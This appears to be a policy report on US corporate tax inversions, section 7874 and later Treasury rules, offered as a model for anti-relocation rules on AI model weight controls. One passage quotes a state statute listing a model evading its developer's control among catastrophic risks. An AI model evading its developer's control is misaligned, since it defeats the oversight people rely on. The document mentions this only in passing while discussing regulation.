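# Corporate Tax Inversions and Anti-Inversion Rules as a Model for Stopping AI Developers from Relocating

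## Company residence, inversions and controls on AI model weights

A corporate inversion is a transaction that puts a foreign parent over a US company while the company's old shareholders keep control of the group. The business usually carries on much as before, but its parent is now legally based in a country such as Ireland, Bermuda or Panama, and the group pays less tax. The Congressional Budget Office, in *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), identified 60 such transactions between 1983 and 2015. Congress responded to inversions in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which disregards the parent's foreign status when the group's ownership has hardly changed.

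AI developers could try a similar move to avoid restrictions on their models rather than taxes. Since 2025 the US government has tried to restrict who may receive the most capable AI models, and some of its restrictions depend on a company's home country. A developer that finds such a restriction burdensome has a motive to change its home country, much as drug companies once had a motive to move their legal home to Ireland.

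### Tax residence

Tax residence is the country that treats a company as its own for tax. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions*, a corporation is domestic if it was created or organized in the United States or under federal or state law, and every other corporation is foreign. A company with a Delaware charter is therefore American even if its directors, staff and customers are all in Singapore, and holding every board meeting in Houston doesn't make a Bermuda company American. The tax lawyer Scott Levine, in *The U.S. Anti-Inversion Regime* (2022), sees the appeal of this rule because a company's tax director need not worry about whether the chief executive spent enough days in Ireland.

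Most other countries consider where a company is run. Britain, Canada and Ireland treat a company as resident if it is chartered there or if its central management and control is there. Germany uses the place of management or the registered office, and China uses the place of incorporation or of effective management. Mexico ignores where a company is chartered. A British group would not escape British tax by creating a holding company chartered in Bermuda if the directors kept running it from London. These tests take more work to apply, because courts must weigh the facts of each case, and a company can end up resident in two countries at once. Levine notes that tax treaties sometimes assign residence to the country of management, but where no treaty applies, both countries may tax the company.

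### Why a foreign parent lowered the bill

Before 2018, the United States taxed domestic corporations at 35 percent on their worldwide income, but taxed foreign corporations only on income from US sources or from a business in the United States. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) describes two features that reduced the cost of US residence. A US company could credit the foreign tax it had paid against its US tax bill. It could also defer US tax on the active profits of its foreign subsidiaries until they paid those profits to the US parent as a dividend. Most passive income, such as interest and royalties, did not qualify for deferral, so the United States generally taxed it in the year the subsidiary earned it.

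The economist Kimberly Clausing described the system as having "more bark than bite". *Corporate Inversions* (Clausing, 2014) found that global firms commonly paid effective tax rates in the teens. But deferral also led companies with large profits booked in low-tax countries to leave the money abroad, because they could not pay it to shareholders without triggering the US tax. Clausing put the total held abroad at nearly $1 trillion in 2014, and *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out* (Neely and Sherrer, 2017) cited estimates as high as $2.5 trillion.

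A simplified example shows how a foreign parent changed a group's tax. Suppose a group earns $100 million in the United States and $100 million in Ireland. Ireland taxed corporate profit at 12.5 percent and had a territorial system, so it generally did not tax its own companies' foreign income. The table gives the group's tax under four arrangements, assuming Ireland taxes interest at the same rate.

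| Arrangement | US tax ($ million) | Irish tax ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US parent, Irish profit stays abroad | 35 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| US parent, Irish profit comes home | 57.5 | 12.5 | 70 |
| Irish parent | 35 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Irish parent, which also collects $20 million of interest from the US business | 28 | 15 | 43 |

When the US parent brings the Irish profit home, it owes the 35 percent US tax minus the 12.5 percent already paid in Ireland, or $22.5 million. An Irish parent doesn't owe this additional tax. Its total tax is the same as that of a US parent that leaves its foreign profit abroad, but the Irish parent can distribute the profit to shareholders.

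The last row shows earnings stripping, which moves profit out of a US subsidiary through deductible payments, mostly interest, to foreign affiliates. The Irish parent lends to the US business, which deducts $20 million of interest and saves $7 million of US tax. Ireland collects $2.5 million on the same interest, so the group saves a net $4.5 million without changing what it makes or sells. Earnings stripping was of little use to a US parent because the United States generally taxed interest as soon as the parent's foreign subsidiaries earned it.

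The example overstates the benefit of inversion in one respect, because it assumes that the new parent owns the Irish business directly. The Congressional Budget Office points out that the United States continued to tax the foreign income of any subsidiary with a US charter, including the old parent, so inverted groups tried to move foreign operations out of the old parent's ownership. Moving existing subsidiaries could trigger tax, so the most straightforward gain came from foreign business that the group built up after the inversion.

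Company accounts show the same pattern. The Congressional Budget Office examined companies that inverted from 1994 through 2014 and were profitable both before and after. It estimated that their worldwide tax expense fell from an average of 29 percent of earnings to 18 percent within a year. US tax expense fell by about $65 million per company and foreign tax expense rose by about $20 million, as one would expect if companies were shifting profit abroad as well as escaping US tax on foreign income. Results varied widely, and some companies' ratio of tax to earnings rose after they inverted.

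### What the US rule tests

In an inversion, unlike an ordinary takeover, the US company's shareholders keep control. If a larger Irish company buys a US one, the tax result is similar, but control passes to new owners, and the Congressional Budget Office does not count the deal as an inversion. It counts a merger as an inversion only when the US company's shareholders own more than half of the combined company. In the early deals, they typically kept full ownership. The Treasury Department found in a 2002 study that every legal form of inversion it examined involved little or no immediate change in operations.

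Section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, is a look-through rule, meaning that it disregards a company's formal home and applies the law according to its owners, parent, management or activity. It overrides the charter test by treating a foreign corporation that has acquired substantially all of a US company's property as domestic for tax purposes if two conditions hold. The old company's shareholders must hold at least 80 percent of the new parent because they held the old stock, and the group must lack substantial business activities in the new parent's country, compared with its business as a whole. The section's other main ownership threshold, 60 percent, does not make the parent domestic.

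Section 7874 applies to a company that moves abroad based on how much of the new foreign parent its old shareholders own and how much business it does in the parent's country. People often take it for a rule against companies that move their address abroad and leave their headquarters at home, but it doesn't contain the word "headquarters" or any test of where the directors meet. If a merger leaves a US company's old shareholders with 55 percent of a new Irish parent, the statute does not apply, even if all the executives stay in Ohio. A company that sends its entire management to Bermuda under a new Bermudian parent is still taxed as American if it has the same shareholders as before and little other business on the island.

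Many inverted firms kept their headquarters in the United States. In the first inversion the Congressional Budget Office identified, the engineering company McDermott International moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama in 1983 but stayed in Houston. Cases like this prompted proposals for a management test. Clausing reports that Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew suggested one in 2014. Marples and Gravelle describe another, in the Biden administration's budget for fiscal year 2022, which would have treated a firm as American if its management and control were in the United States. Congress has not added either to section 7874, so a rule modeled on the current US one would test who a company's shareholders are, with an exception for real business abroad.

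### Model weights and what a control can attach to

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, describes how weights are produced. Developers first design the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. Before training, the outputs are mostly meaningless. A training algorithm then runs large amounts of data through the model, scores the results, and adjusts the weights to change how much each operation counts. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, so much of a model's value lies in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

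The Bureau gave several reasons for a state to care who holds that copy. Advanced models could help people without expert training design chemical or biological weapons. They could also support offensive cyber operations, military planning and mass surveillance. Any export raises the risk that someone steals the weights or passes them on, even when the first recipient is a trustworthy company in an allied country. A 2025 California statute on the most capable models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), addresses overlapping dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-enabled cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The statute requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not restrict where the weights may go.

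A weight control is a legal restriction on transferring, publishing or giving access to weights. Such controls have drawbacks. The Bureau acknowledged that foreign users might find beneficial applications that American firms would not, and that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers there. How a control works depends heavily on what the law applies it to.

An item-based control applies to the weights themselves. The Bureau's January 2025 rule was a control of this kind. It put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list, regardless of who exported them, and required a licence to send them to any recipient in any country. It covered only closed-weight models, whose weights the developer has not published.

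A person-based control depends on who receives the technology. US export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as covering even the use of the models by foreign nationals. The control was also partly item-based, because the letter named particular models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog contrasts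 the letter's deemed-export theory with the alternative of classifying the models on the control list.

A home-based control depends on a company's home country. The January 2025 rule also included one, as an exception. According to the law firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, exporters could send the controlled weights without a licence to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in certain allied and partner countries. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain. As its reason for looking at ultimate parents, the Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy advanced chips.

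### The parts of a relocation

"Moving abroad" can mean several things for a company. Desai (2009) argued that a firm's legal home, its financial home and the homes of its managers no longer need to be in the same place, and that firms were already separating them. For example, Omnicom, a US advertising company, planned to merge with a French rival under a Dutch holding company that would be resident in Britain for tax. The two companies abandoned the merger in May 2014. Marples and Gravelle cite a press report from two weeks earlier that the merger had become tangled in tax red tape, so such a split is not always easy to arrange.

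An AI developer can move its legal parent, management, staff, computing power and model weights abroad independently of one another. Founders can set up a foreign parent with lawyers and a shareholder vote while every researcher stays in San Francisco. A typical early inversion moved the legal parent and little else. Executives can also leave and run the company from London, or the developer can train or run its models in a foreign data centre and remain American in every other respect. Weights can cross a border as a file.

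Whether moving helps the developer depends on the type of control. Under an item-based control, a new Irish parent changes very little, because sending weights from a server in Virginia to one in Dublin is still an export. Under a person-based control, the move leaves the nationality of the staff unchanged and may even backfire, because the new parent could itself count as a foreign recipient. A change of home might defeat a home-based control, but the difficulty depends on how the law defines home. If home means the place of incorporation, paperwork may be enough. If it means headquarters, the people who run the company may have to move. If the law follows ownership, as section 7874 does, the developer would need new shareholders.

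The exception in the January 2025 rule depended on the recipient's home country. A developer that relocates can be on both sides of a transfer, with a US subsidiary sending weights to its own foreign parent. This raises the questions of whether a developer can escape a weight control of this kind by changing its home country, and whether a look-through rule could stop it.

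## Moves on paper and the 2004 law that ended most of them

McDermott, a Houston engineering company, moved its tax residence to Panama in 1983 using a foreign company it already owned. McDermott, Inc., a Delaware corporation, owned a Panamanian subsidiary called McDermott International. The board decided to have the Panamanian company own the American one instead. Gee, a federal appeals judge, described the deal in a 1989 tax case involving two of the shareholders, and noted that the Tax Court had found that the motive was to lower corporate taxes.

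The next known inversion after McDermott's came in 1994, when Helen of Troy, a Texas company that sold hair dryers, moved abroad. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah described this history in October 2002 hearing testimony, published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Corporate Inversion* (2003). McDermott's move led Congress to add a subsection to the tax code, and after Helen of Troy's move, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) made shareholders pay tax when their company inverted. But the new parent companies still counted as foreign, and companies kept inverting.

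### How a naked inversion works

A "naked" inversion involves no independent foreign company. The US company sets up a foreign subsidiary, and the subsidiary then acquires the US company. The Senate Finance Committee's *Reversing the Expatriation of Profits Offshore Act* (2002), a report on an early anti-inversion bill, describes a typical version. With Bermuda as the destination, it works like this:

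1. The US company forms a new company in Bermuda.
2. The Bermudian company forms a US subsidiary of its own, which exists only for the merger.
3. That subsidiary merges into the original US company, which survives and now belongs to the Bermudian company.
4. The US company's shareholders give up their shares and receive shares in the Bermudian company.

The shareholders now own the same business through a parent with a Bermudian charter. Before the 2004 law, that charter alone made the parent foreign for US tax. Some companies merged the US parent into a new foreign corporation without a merger subsidiary, a transaction the committee called an asset inversion.

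Inverting triggered a tax, which the committee called a "toll charge". In a share exchange, the tax code treated US shareholders as if they had sold their old shares. Someone who had paid $40 for a share and received a Bermudian share worth $100 owed tax on a gain of $60, despite receiving no cash. Someone who had paid $120 could not claim the $20 loss. In an asset inversion, the company generally paid tax as if it had sold everything it owned, and the shareholders usually owed nothing. The Treasury Department later required companies that inverted in 2002 to send shareholders a form showing the value of what they had received, as a reminder to report the gain.

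The toll charge was a weak deterrent when share prices were low. Shareholders with no gain owed nothing, and neither did tax-exempt investors such as retirement accounts. A company with past losses could also use them to offset its own gain.

### The move to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands

The first cluster of inversions came between 1999 and 2002. Marples and Gravelle report that many of the new parent companies were in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had well-developed legal systems, good communications and no corporate income tax.

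Avi-Yonah traced the timing to Tyco, a New Hampshire conglomerate. In 1997 Tyco bought ADT, a security company based in Bermuda, through a reverse merger that made the Bermudian company the parent. Since Tyco combined with an existing foreign company, this was not strictly a naked inversion. Investment bankers had assumed that investors would mark down a company that reincorporated in Bermuda, out of concern for its reputation and for shareholders' rights. Tyco's experience persuaded them otherwise, and share prices rose at several companies that followed. Their shares still traded on US exchanges under US securities law, and they kept their places in indexes such as the S&P 500. The market decline of 2000 and 2001 then reduced the toll charge.

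Companies were open about moving to save tax. Tyco put its tax saving at about $400 million in 2001, and the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand expected its move to add $40 million a year to net earnings. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, a partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young told clients in a webcast that the gain in earnings was large enough that "maybe the patriotism issue should take a back seat". Senator Byron Dorgan played the clip at the October 2002 hearing.

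By then Stanley Works, a well-known toolmaker from New Britain, Connecticut, had already backed down from a plan it announced in 2002 to reincorporate in Bermuda. The fullest account in the Senate Appropriations Committee record comes from an opponent, Connecticut's attorney general Richard Blumenthal, who testified that the company stood to save $20 million to $30 million, while its shareholders would owe $150 million in capital gains tax. The expected rise in the share price would have added $17.5 million to the value of the chief executive's stock options.

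Stanley Works sent two conflicting notices about the shareholder vote to employees who held shares through its retirement plan. Under one, a failure to vote counted as a "no", and under the other, the plan's administrator could vote in the employee's place. Blumenthal sued and halted the vote, then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In June the company issued a revised statement warning that shareholders might have weaker rights under Bermuda law, and the board later abandoned the plan to move. Blumenthal pointed out that this left Stanley Works at a disadvantage, because its competitors Ingersoll-Rand and Cooper Industries had already moved.

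### The Treasury's 2002 study

The Treasury Department began studying the deals in February 2002 and published its report on May 17. *Testimony of Pamela Olson, Assistant Secretary (Tax Policy)* summarized it for the Senate that October. The Treasury concluded that companies were leaving largely to save tax. The weak stock market had made leaving cheaper but was not the motive. A week after the report appeared, the tax section of the New York State Bar Association (2002) wrote to the Treasury and described some of the deals as "largely formalistic restructurings".

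According to Marples and Gravelle, the study found that inversions eroded the US tax base, gave foreign-controlled firms a cost advantage and weakened public confidence that the tax system was fair. Olson told the senators that the Treasury had no estimate of the lost revenue beyond the companies' own figures, though the loss could run into billions of dollars.

After meeting companies and their advisers, Treasury officials decided that the main attraction of inversions was earnings stripping, which reduced the tax on profits made inside the United States. Olson called it "the juice in the transactions". The Treasury's leading proposal was to limit deductions for interest on loans from related companies. Olson also wanted the response to cover foreign-based groups however they had become foreign. She warned that a rule aimed only at inversions might push companies toward other deals with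 the same tax result. A foreign company could take over a US one, or a new business could incorporate abroad from the start. Section 7874 does not apply to a business that starts abroad, because the foreign parent has no US company to acquire.

The Treasury also saw inversions as evidence that US taxes on foreign income put American companies at a disadvantage. Avi-Yonah disagreed. He argued that US companies would still invert if Congress stopped taxing their active foreign income, because a foreign parent would let them strip US profits and collect interest and other passive income abroad free of US tax. Most of America's trading partners taxed their own multinationals on such passive income. The Treasury's finding about earnings stripping supports his point about US profits.

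### Choosing ownership as the test

If a foreign charter no longer made a company foreign, Congress needed another test. Avi-Yonah proposed looking at where the chief executive and other top officers ran the business from day to day. He reasoned that executives would not want to live in Bermuda to save the company tax, and that a large company was hard to run from a distance. He thought this kind of test helped explain why few European companies had inverted. He also doubted that the test should look at shareholders, since managers care more about what happens inside a company than about who owns its stock.

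A management test is easy to avoid if it depends only on where the board meets, because directors can fly to Bermuda twice a year. Avi-Yonah acknowledged that many former British colonies had applied the test in this mechanical way. His version looked at where the officers were instead, though it left companies with more uncertainty than a test based on the charter.

Congress instead based its test on how much of the new parent the old shareholders owned. In a June 2002 report, the Senate Finance Committee said it believed that a deal had little or no effect or purpose apart from tax if they held at least 80 percent, and that the law should disregard such a deal. Below 80 percent, a deal might have enough business substance for the law to respect it, but it still deserved closer scrutiny. The committee's bill set the lower limit for this scrutiny at just over 50 percent, and the law that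 Congress eventually passed set it at 60 percent.

### Section 7874 as enacted

Congress enacted section 7874 in October 2004 as part of the American Jobs Creation Act. The text in the Internal Revenue Code applies to a foreign corporation when three conditions hold:

- Under a plan or a series of related transactions, the foreign corporation directly or indirectly acquires substantially all the properties of a US corporation.
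- The US corporation's former shareholders then hold at least 60 percent of the foreign corporation's stock, by vote or by value, because they held stock in the US corporation.
- The foreign corporation's group lacks substantial business activities in the country where the corporation has its charter, compared with the group's business as a whole.

The word "indirectly" matters in the first condition because in a naked inversion the foreign parent acquires the US company's shares and leaves the company's factories and patents where they are. The section applies a similar test to partnerships. The consulting firm Accenture had placed partnership assets under a Bermudian company in 2001.

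Only shares received for stock in the old US company count toward the 60 percent ownership threshold in the second condition. If an investor also owned part of the foreign firm before a merger, the shares received for that stake do not count. A deal can meet the test by either vote or value, so one that leaves the old shareholders with 70 percent of the value and 85 percent of the votes would meet even an 80 percent test.

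In the third condition, "the group" means the foreign corporation and the companies connected to it by chains of more than 50 percent ownership. The statute does not specify how much business is substantial.

The tax consequences depend on the ownership percentage. At 80 percent or more, the foreign parent is treated as domestic throughout the tax code, so the group gains no tax advantage from reincorporating abroad. The Finance Committee noted that under its version of this rule, shareholders would not owe the toll charge, because the parent would not have left the United States for tax purposes.

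If the US company's former shareholders own at least 60 percent but less than 80 percent of the new parent, the parent remains foreign, but the US company loses reliefs that would normally reduce the tax on moving its assets out. The statute calls the income from such moves "inversion gain". It includes gains from transferring shares or other property, and income from licensing property, whether as part of the deal or afterwards to a related foreign company. Sales of inventory to related companies after the deal are exempt. In each year from the acquisition until ten years after it, the US company's taxable income cannot be less than its inversion gain for that year.

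Suppose a US company transfers patents to its new foreign parent at a gain of $100 million and has $100 million of unused losses from earlier years. Normally the losses would cancel the gain and the company would owe nothing. Section 7874 taxes the gain in full, so the company would have owed $35 million at the 35 percent rate then in effect. Foreign tax credits do not reduce the bill, because the statute treats inversion gain as US income.

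This tax makes it more expensive to move assets out but does little to reduce the later savings. The Finance Committee's 2002 bill would also have tightened the limits on interest deductions for inverted companies and required them to apply to the IRS every year for an agreement on their dealings with related companies. Section 7874 contains neither provision, so a group in the 60 to 80 percent range could still use earnings stripping, which the Treasury had found to be the main attraction of inverting.

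### How large the foreign partner must be

The ownership percentage is easy to calculate for a simple merger. Let U be the value of the US company and F the value of the foreign one. If both sets of shareholders receive only shares in the new parent, in proportion to what they put in, the US company's shareholders end up with

U / (U + F)

of the total. To get below 80 percent, U must be less than 0.8 × (U + F). Subtracting 0.8U from both sides gives 0.2U < 0.8F, so F must be more than a quarter of U. To get below 60 percent, U must be less than 0.6 × (U + F), which gives 0.4U < 0.6F, so F must be more than two thirds of U.

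The table shows the result for a US company worth $100 million, assuming that the group has little business in the parent's country.

| Value of foreign firm ($ million) | Ownership percentage | Result under section 7874 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Parent counts as a US company |
| 20 | 83.3 | Parent counts as a US company |
| 25 | 80 | Parent counts as a US company |
| 40 | 71.4 | Parent stays foreign, with full tax on inversion gain |
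| 70 | 58.8 | Section does not apply |

In a naked inversion there is no foreign partner, so F is zero and the ownership percentage is 100. The same would be true if an AI developer with no real business in Bermuda put a Bermudian parent over itself, and the parent would be taxed as an American company despite its foreign charter.

A company might try to lower the percentage by bringing in new shareholders instead of a foreign partner. If a new Bermudian parent gave the company's shareholders $100 million of stock and sold another $30 million to the public, the original shareholders would hold 77 percent. Section 7874 excludes stock that the parent sells in a public offering related to the deal, which brings the figure back to 100 percent. It also excludes shares that members of the corporate group hold in the parent.

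Other provisions make the law harder to avoid. If the foreign corporation acquires the US company's properties within two years before or after it meets the ownership test, the law presumes that both were part of a plan. This makes it harder to split an inversion into steps that look unrelated. The law also disregards property transfers that are part of a plan if a principal purpose of the plan is to avoid the law. The Treasury may write regulations that treat options as stock, or that treat stock as if it were not stock. A company cannot use a tax treaty to escape the law.

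### A law with an earlier starting date

Congress passed the law in October 2004 but applied it to acquisitions completed after March 4, 2003, so companies could not avoid it by rushing deals through while Congress debated. The Congressional Budget Office reports that inversions slowed in 2003 because companies expected the legislation to be retroactive.

Companies that had completed their moves by the cut-off date kept their foreign status, so Ingersoll-Rand and Cooper Industries kept the advantage over Stanley Works that Blumenthal had complained about. The Finance Committee's 2002 bill would have been harder on earlier deals, because it would have applied its lesser penalties to inversions completed after 1996.

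### Penalties outside the corporate tax

Congress also taxed the people who approve inversions. Since 2005, officers and directors of inverting companies have generally owed a 15 percent excise tax on their stock-based pay from six months before the inversion to six months after it. This tax takes back some of what executives gain from the deal. The chief executive of Stanley Works, for example, had stood to gain from an inversion that would have left many shareholders with a tax bill.

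The government could also refuse to buy from inverted companies. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 barred the Department of Homeland Security from giving them contracts, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that other rules restrict agencies from dealing with them. Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell objected to such bans at the October 2002 hearing, arguing that the companies still employed thousands of Americans and that the government might come to depend on foreign suppliers if they lost the work. A ban also has less effect on companies that sell little to the government.

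### What the law stopped and what it left open

Marples and Gravelle conclude that the 2004 act effectively ended moves to tax havens where a company did no real business. It is hard to say how much of the decline the statute caused. Olson told the Senate in October 2002, two years before Congress acted, that public attention had essentially brought the deals to a halt, though her evidence about the advisers who marketed the deals was anecdotal. She still wanted Congress to change the law. Publicity had stopped Stanley Works but might not have stopped a less familiar company or one whose state attorney general was less determined.

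Companies that wanted a foreign parent without giving up control still had two ways to get one. A group with substantial business in another country could carry out a naked inversion there, keeping the same shareholders. The statute gave no figure for "substantial", so the Treasury set it at 10 percent of the group's activity and later raised it to 25 percent. A US company could also merge with a foreign company worth more than a quarter as much as itself, which brought the ownership percentage below 80. Neither method was practical in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands for most companies, so after 2004 they looked to larger economies such as Britain, Canada and Ireland.

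## Mergers with smaller foreign firms and Treasury's 2012–2015 rules

After 2004, several US companies moved their legal home abroad under the exception for substantial business activities, until the Treasury tightened that exception in 2012. Mergers with smaller foreign companies then became the usual method, and the Treasury responded in 2014 and 2015 with rules on calculating the ownership percentage.

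### Companies with business in Britain

The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Inversions: Frequently Asked Legal Questions* (2016) traces how the IRS interpreted "substantial", which section 7874 does not define. From 2006, a group qualified automatically if at least 10 percent of its employees, assets and sales were in the country. A group that fell short could still try to qualify based on its circumstances, such as its history in the country and the strategic importance of the local business. In 2009 the IRS withdrew the 10 percent option, amid concerns that companies were exploiting it, but kept the test based on circumstances.

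The coffee chain Tim Hortons used the exemption in 2009 to return to Canada, where it began. The US burger chain Wendy's had bought it in 1995 and spun it off in 2006. Marples and Gravelle, citing the tax scholar Bret Wells, list three other companies that used the exemption to move to Britain: the insurance firm Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan. Drilling in the North Sea may have helped Ensco and Rowan qualify. None of the three needed a merger partner, so their moves were naked inversions, like the earlier moves to Bermuda.

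Britain had become more attractive to such companies. It adopted a territorial system in 2009 and was cutting its corporate tax rate, which reached 20 percent by 2015. European court decisions had limited its power to tax profits that British companies kept in low-tax countries. In August 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* counted ten US companies that had moved abroad since 2009, six of them in roughly the previous year.

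That summer the Treasury replaced the test of circumstances with a fixed threshold. A group now needed at least 25 percent of each of the following in the parent's country:

- its employees, measured both by number and by pay
- its assets, by value
- its income

A driller with 30 percent of its staff, payroll and rigs in Britain but only 20 percent of its income there would fail. The IRS argued that a fixed number would give companies more certainty and be easier to administer. The Congressional Research Service reported critics' objections that few multinationals could meet the standard, even those with legitimate business in the country, and that the IRS had exceeded its authority. It predicted that a court would probably defer to the IRS under the legal doctrine of the time. The IRS kept the 25 percent figure in its final 2015 regulations.

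Marples and Gravelle conclude that the change effectively closed off this method, though the cash-machine operator Cardtronics still announced a move to Britain under the test in May 2016. A company that fell short of the test would have had to move staff, assets and income abroad to qualify, which is expensive and hard to undo. It could leave its operations in place if it merged with a smaller foreign firm instead.

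### Eaton and Cooper

The tax lawyer J. Brian Davis (2015) thought it was no coincidence that inversions by merger became more common, and internal restructurings less common, after the IRS began tightening the activity test in 2009. In a typical merger deal, according to the Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2016), a US group buys a smaller foreign company and puts the merged group's tax residence abroad, usually in a low-tax country.

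In May 2012 the American manufacturer Eaton announced that it would buy Cooper Industries. Cooper had moved before the 2004 law and now had an Irish charter, though Marples and Gravelle report that it was still effectively headquartered in the United States. Both companies would come under a new Irish parent led by Eaton's chairman and chief executive. Eaton's shareholders would own 73 percent of the new parent and Cooper's would own 27 percent.

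With Eaton's former shareholders owning 73 percent of it, the Irish parent counted as foreign, and section 7874 taxed only the inversion gain. Eaton expected to save $535 million in 2016, including $165 million in tax benefits.

These figures bear on a dispute over whether the mergers were really inversions. Some commentators argued that they were genuine business combinations, unlike the shell companies of the Bermuda era. The Treasury Department held that their primary purpose was typically to reduce tax. Eaton estimated that more than two thirds of the savings were unrelated to tax, which supports the commentators. But a merged company with a US parent could presumably have made most of those savings too. Eaton may have had a good business reason to buy Cooper and only a tax reason to put the parent in Ireland, and the ownership percentage does not distinguish between the two decisions.

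### The rush of 2014

In the summer of 2014, three well-known companies announced deals within about ten weeks. In June the medical device maker Medtronic agreed to buy Covidien, a rival based in Ireland. In July the drug company AbbVie agreed to buy Shire. Flynt's *Notice 2014-52* (2014) puts the price at $54.8 billion and reports a forecast that AbbVie's tax rate would fall from 22 percent to 13 percent by 2016. AbbVie's chief executive called the deal primarily strategic but said that US tax put the company at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Flynt describes Shire as a British company, while Marples and Gravelle describe it as Irish.

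In August Burger King announced that it would merge with Tim Hortons and put the combined company's headquarters in Canada. Tim Hortons could serve as the Canadian partner because it had used the activity exemption to move there five years earlier. Burger King was much smaller than AbbVie, but it attracted a great deal of attention because it was a household name.

Most inversions then left the U.S. company's shareholders with between 60 and 80 percent of the merged company, according to Treasury figures that Flynt cites. In July, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew asked Congress for a retroactive law against the deals and called for "a new sense of economic patriotism". Congress did not pass one, and on September 22 the Treasury and the IRS acted on their own.

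### How the 2014 notice changed the ownership calculation

The IRS's *Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions* (2014), known as Notice 2014-52, announced regulations the government planned to write later, but its ownership rules applied to any deal completed from the day of the announcement. Companies that had signed merger agreements but not yet closed them, including Medtronic, AbbVie and Burger King, therefore had to reconsider their plans.

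The ownership percentage is the stock a company's old shareholders received for their shares, divided by all the stock that counts. A company could get below 80 percent by reducing the numerator or increasing the denominator. The government undid such adjustments by using its power to disregard stock.

One technique was to merge with a foreign company that held a lot of cash or securities, sometimes called a "cash box". The company's real business might be too small to bring the percentage below 80, but its cash raised its value, so its owners received more stock in the merged group. Earlier regulations excluded stock that the foreign company issued for new cash as part of the deal, but not stock attributable to cash it already had.

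If more than half of the foreign group's property is passive (cash, securities and similar assets), the notice excludes a matching share of the foreign owners' stock from the denominator. In the IRS's example, the new parent has 100 shares. The US company's former owner receives 76, and the foreign company's owner already has 20 and buys 4 more for $50 million in cash. The foreign company also owns $150 million of other passive assets and a business worth $100 million.

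Passive assets make up $200 million of the $300 million total, so the rule applies. The 4 shares issued for $50 million in cash are already excluded from the calculation, so the IRS excludes that cash too. Of the remaining $250 million, $150 million, or 60 percent, is passive, so the rule removes 60 percent of the other 20 shares.

| Stock in the new parent | Shares | Counted before the notice | Counted after the notice |
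|---|---|---|---|
| US company's former owner | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Foreign owner, bought for cash in the deal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign owner, held already | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 84 |
| Ownership percentage | | 79.2 | 90.5 |

The notice changes the parent from narrowly foreign to clearly domestic. But the rule has its own threshold, so a foreign partner with 49 percent of its property in cash would still count in full unless the IRS could show a plan to avoid the law. The notice exempted banks and some other financial businesses, which hold such assets in the ordinary course of business, and the IRS widened the exemption for insurers a year later.

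A US company could also reduce its own value before the merger by paying a large dividend. Suppose a US company worth $100 million wants to merge with a foreign one worth $20 million. The US company's shareholders would own 83.3 percent of the new parent. If the company first pays them $25 million, it is worth $75 million, and they would own 78.9 percent. Their total wealth is the same, but $25 million of it is now in cash.

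Under the notice, the IRS disregards unusually large payments in the 36 months before the deal. A year's payments are unusually large to the extent that they exceed 110 percent of the yearly average over the preceding three years. If the company in the example had been paying an average of $2 million a year, the limit would be $2.2 million, and the IRS would add the other $22.8 million back to the company's value. The company would then be treated as worth $97.8 million, and the ownership percentage would be 83. The rule covers share buybacks as well as dividends, and it applies regardless of the company's reason for paying.

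This correction could go too far, leading Section 7874 to treat a US company's former shareholders as the main owners of a foreign company in which they held nothing. Suppose an investor sets up a foreign company with cash and uses it to buy a US company outright, shortly after the US company has paid a large dividend. The ownership calculation excludes the investor's stock because the foreign company issued it for cash, but it includes the dividend as if the former shareholders still had a stake in the business. The IRS added an exception in 2015 for deals in which the former owners actually keep less than 5 percent.

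A third technique, the "spinversion", moved only part of a US company abroad. The company transferred a subsidiary to a new foreign parent in exchange for all the parent's stock, then distributed that stock to its own shareholders. Sara Lee, for example, spun off DE Master Blenders 1753, a Dutch coffee business it had acquired in 1978, and the business returned to the Netherlands as an independent company.

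Spin-offs raised a problem because section 7874 generally ignores stock held by members of the same corporate group. A US company that briefly held the new parent's stock before distributing it could argue that the stock belonged to a group member and so did not count toward the threshold. Under the notice, the stock counts if the company distributes it as part of the same plan. In the IRS's example, a US company receives 100 shares and distributes all of them, so the ownership percentage is 100 and the new parent is domestic. If the company that spins off the US subsidiary is itself foreign, the percentage can be zero under the notice, because the subsidiary already belonged to a foreign group.

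### Loans from foreign subsidiaries

The 2014 notice also reduced what companies could gain from a completed inversion. Many had large untaxed profits in foreign subsidiaries. They could not avoid the US tax on dividends by borrowing the money instead, because section 956 of the tax code generally treats a loan from a foreign subsidiary to its US parent as a dividend.

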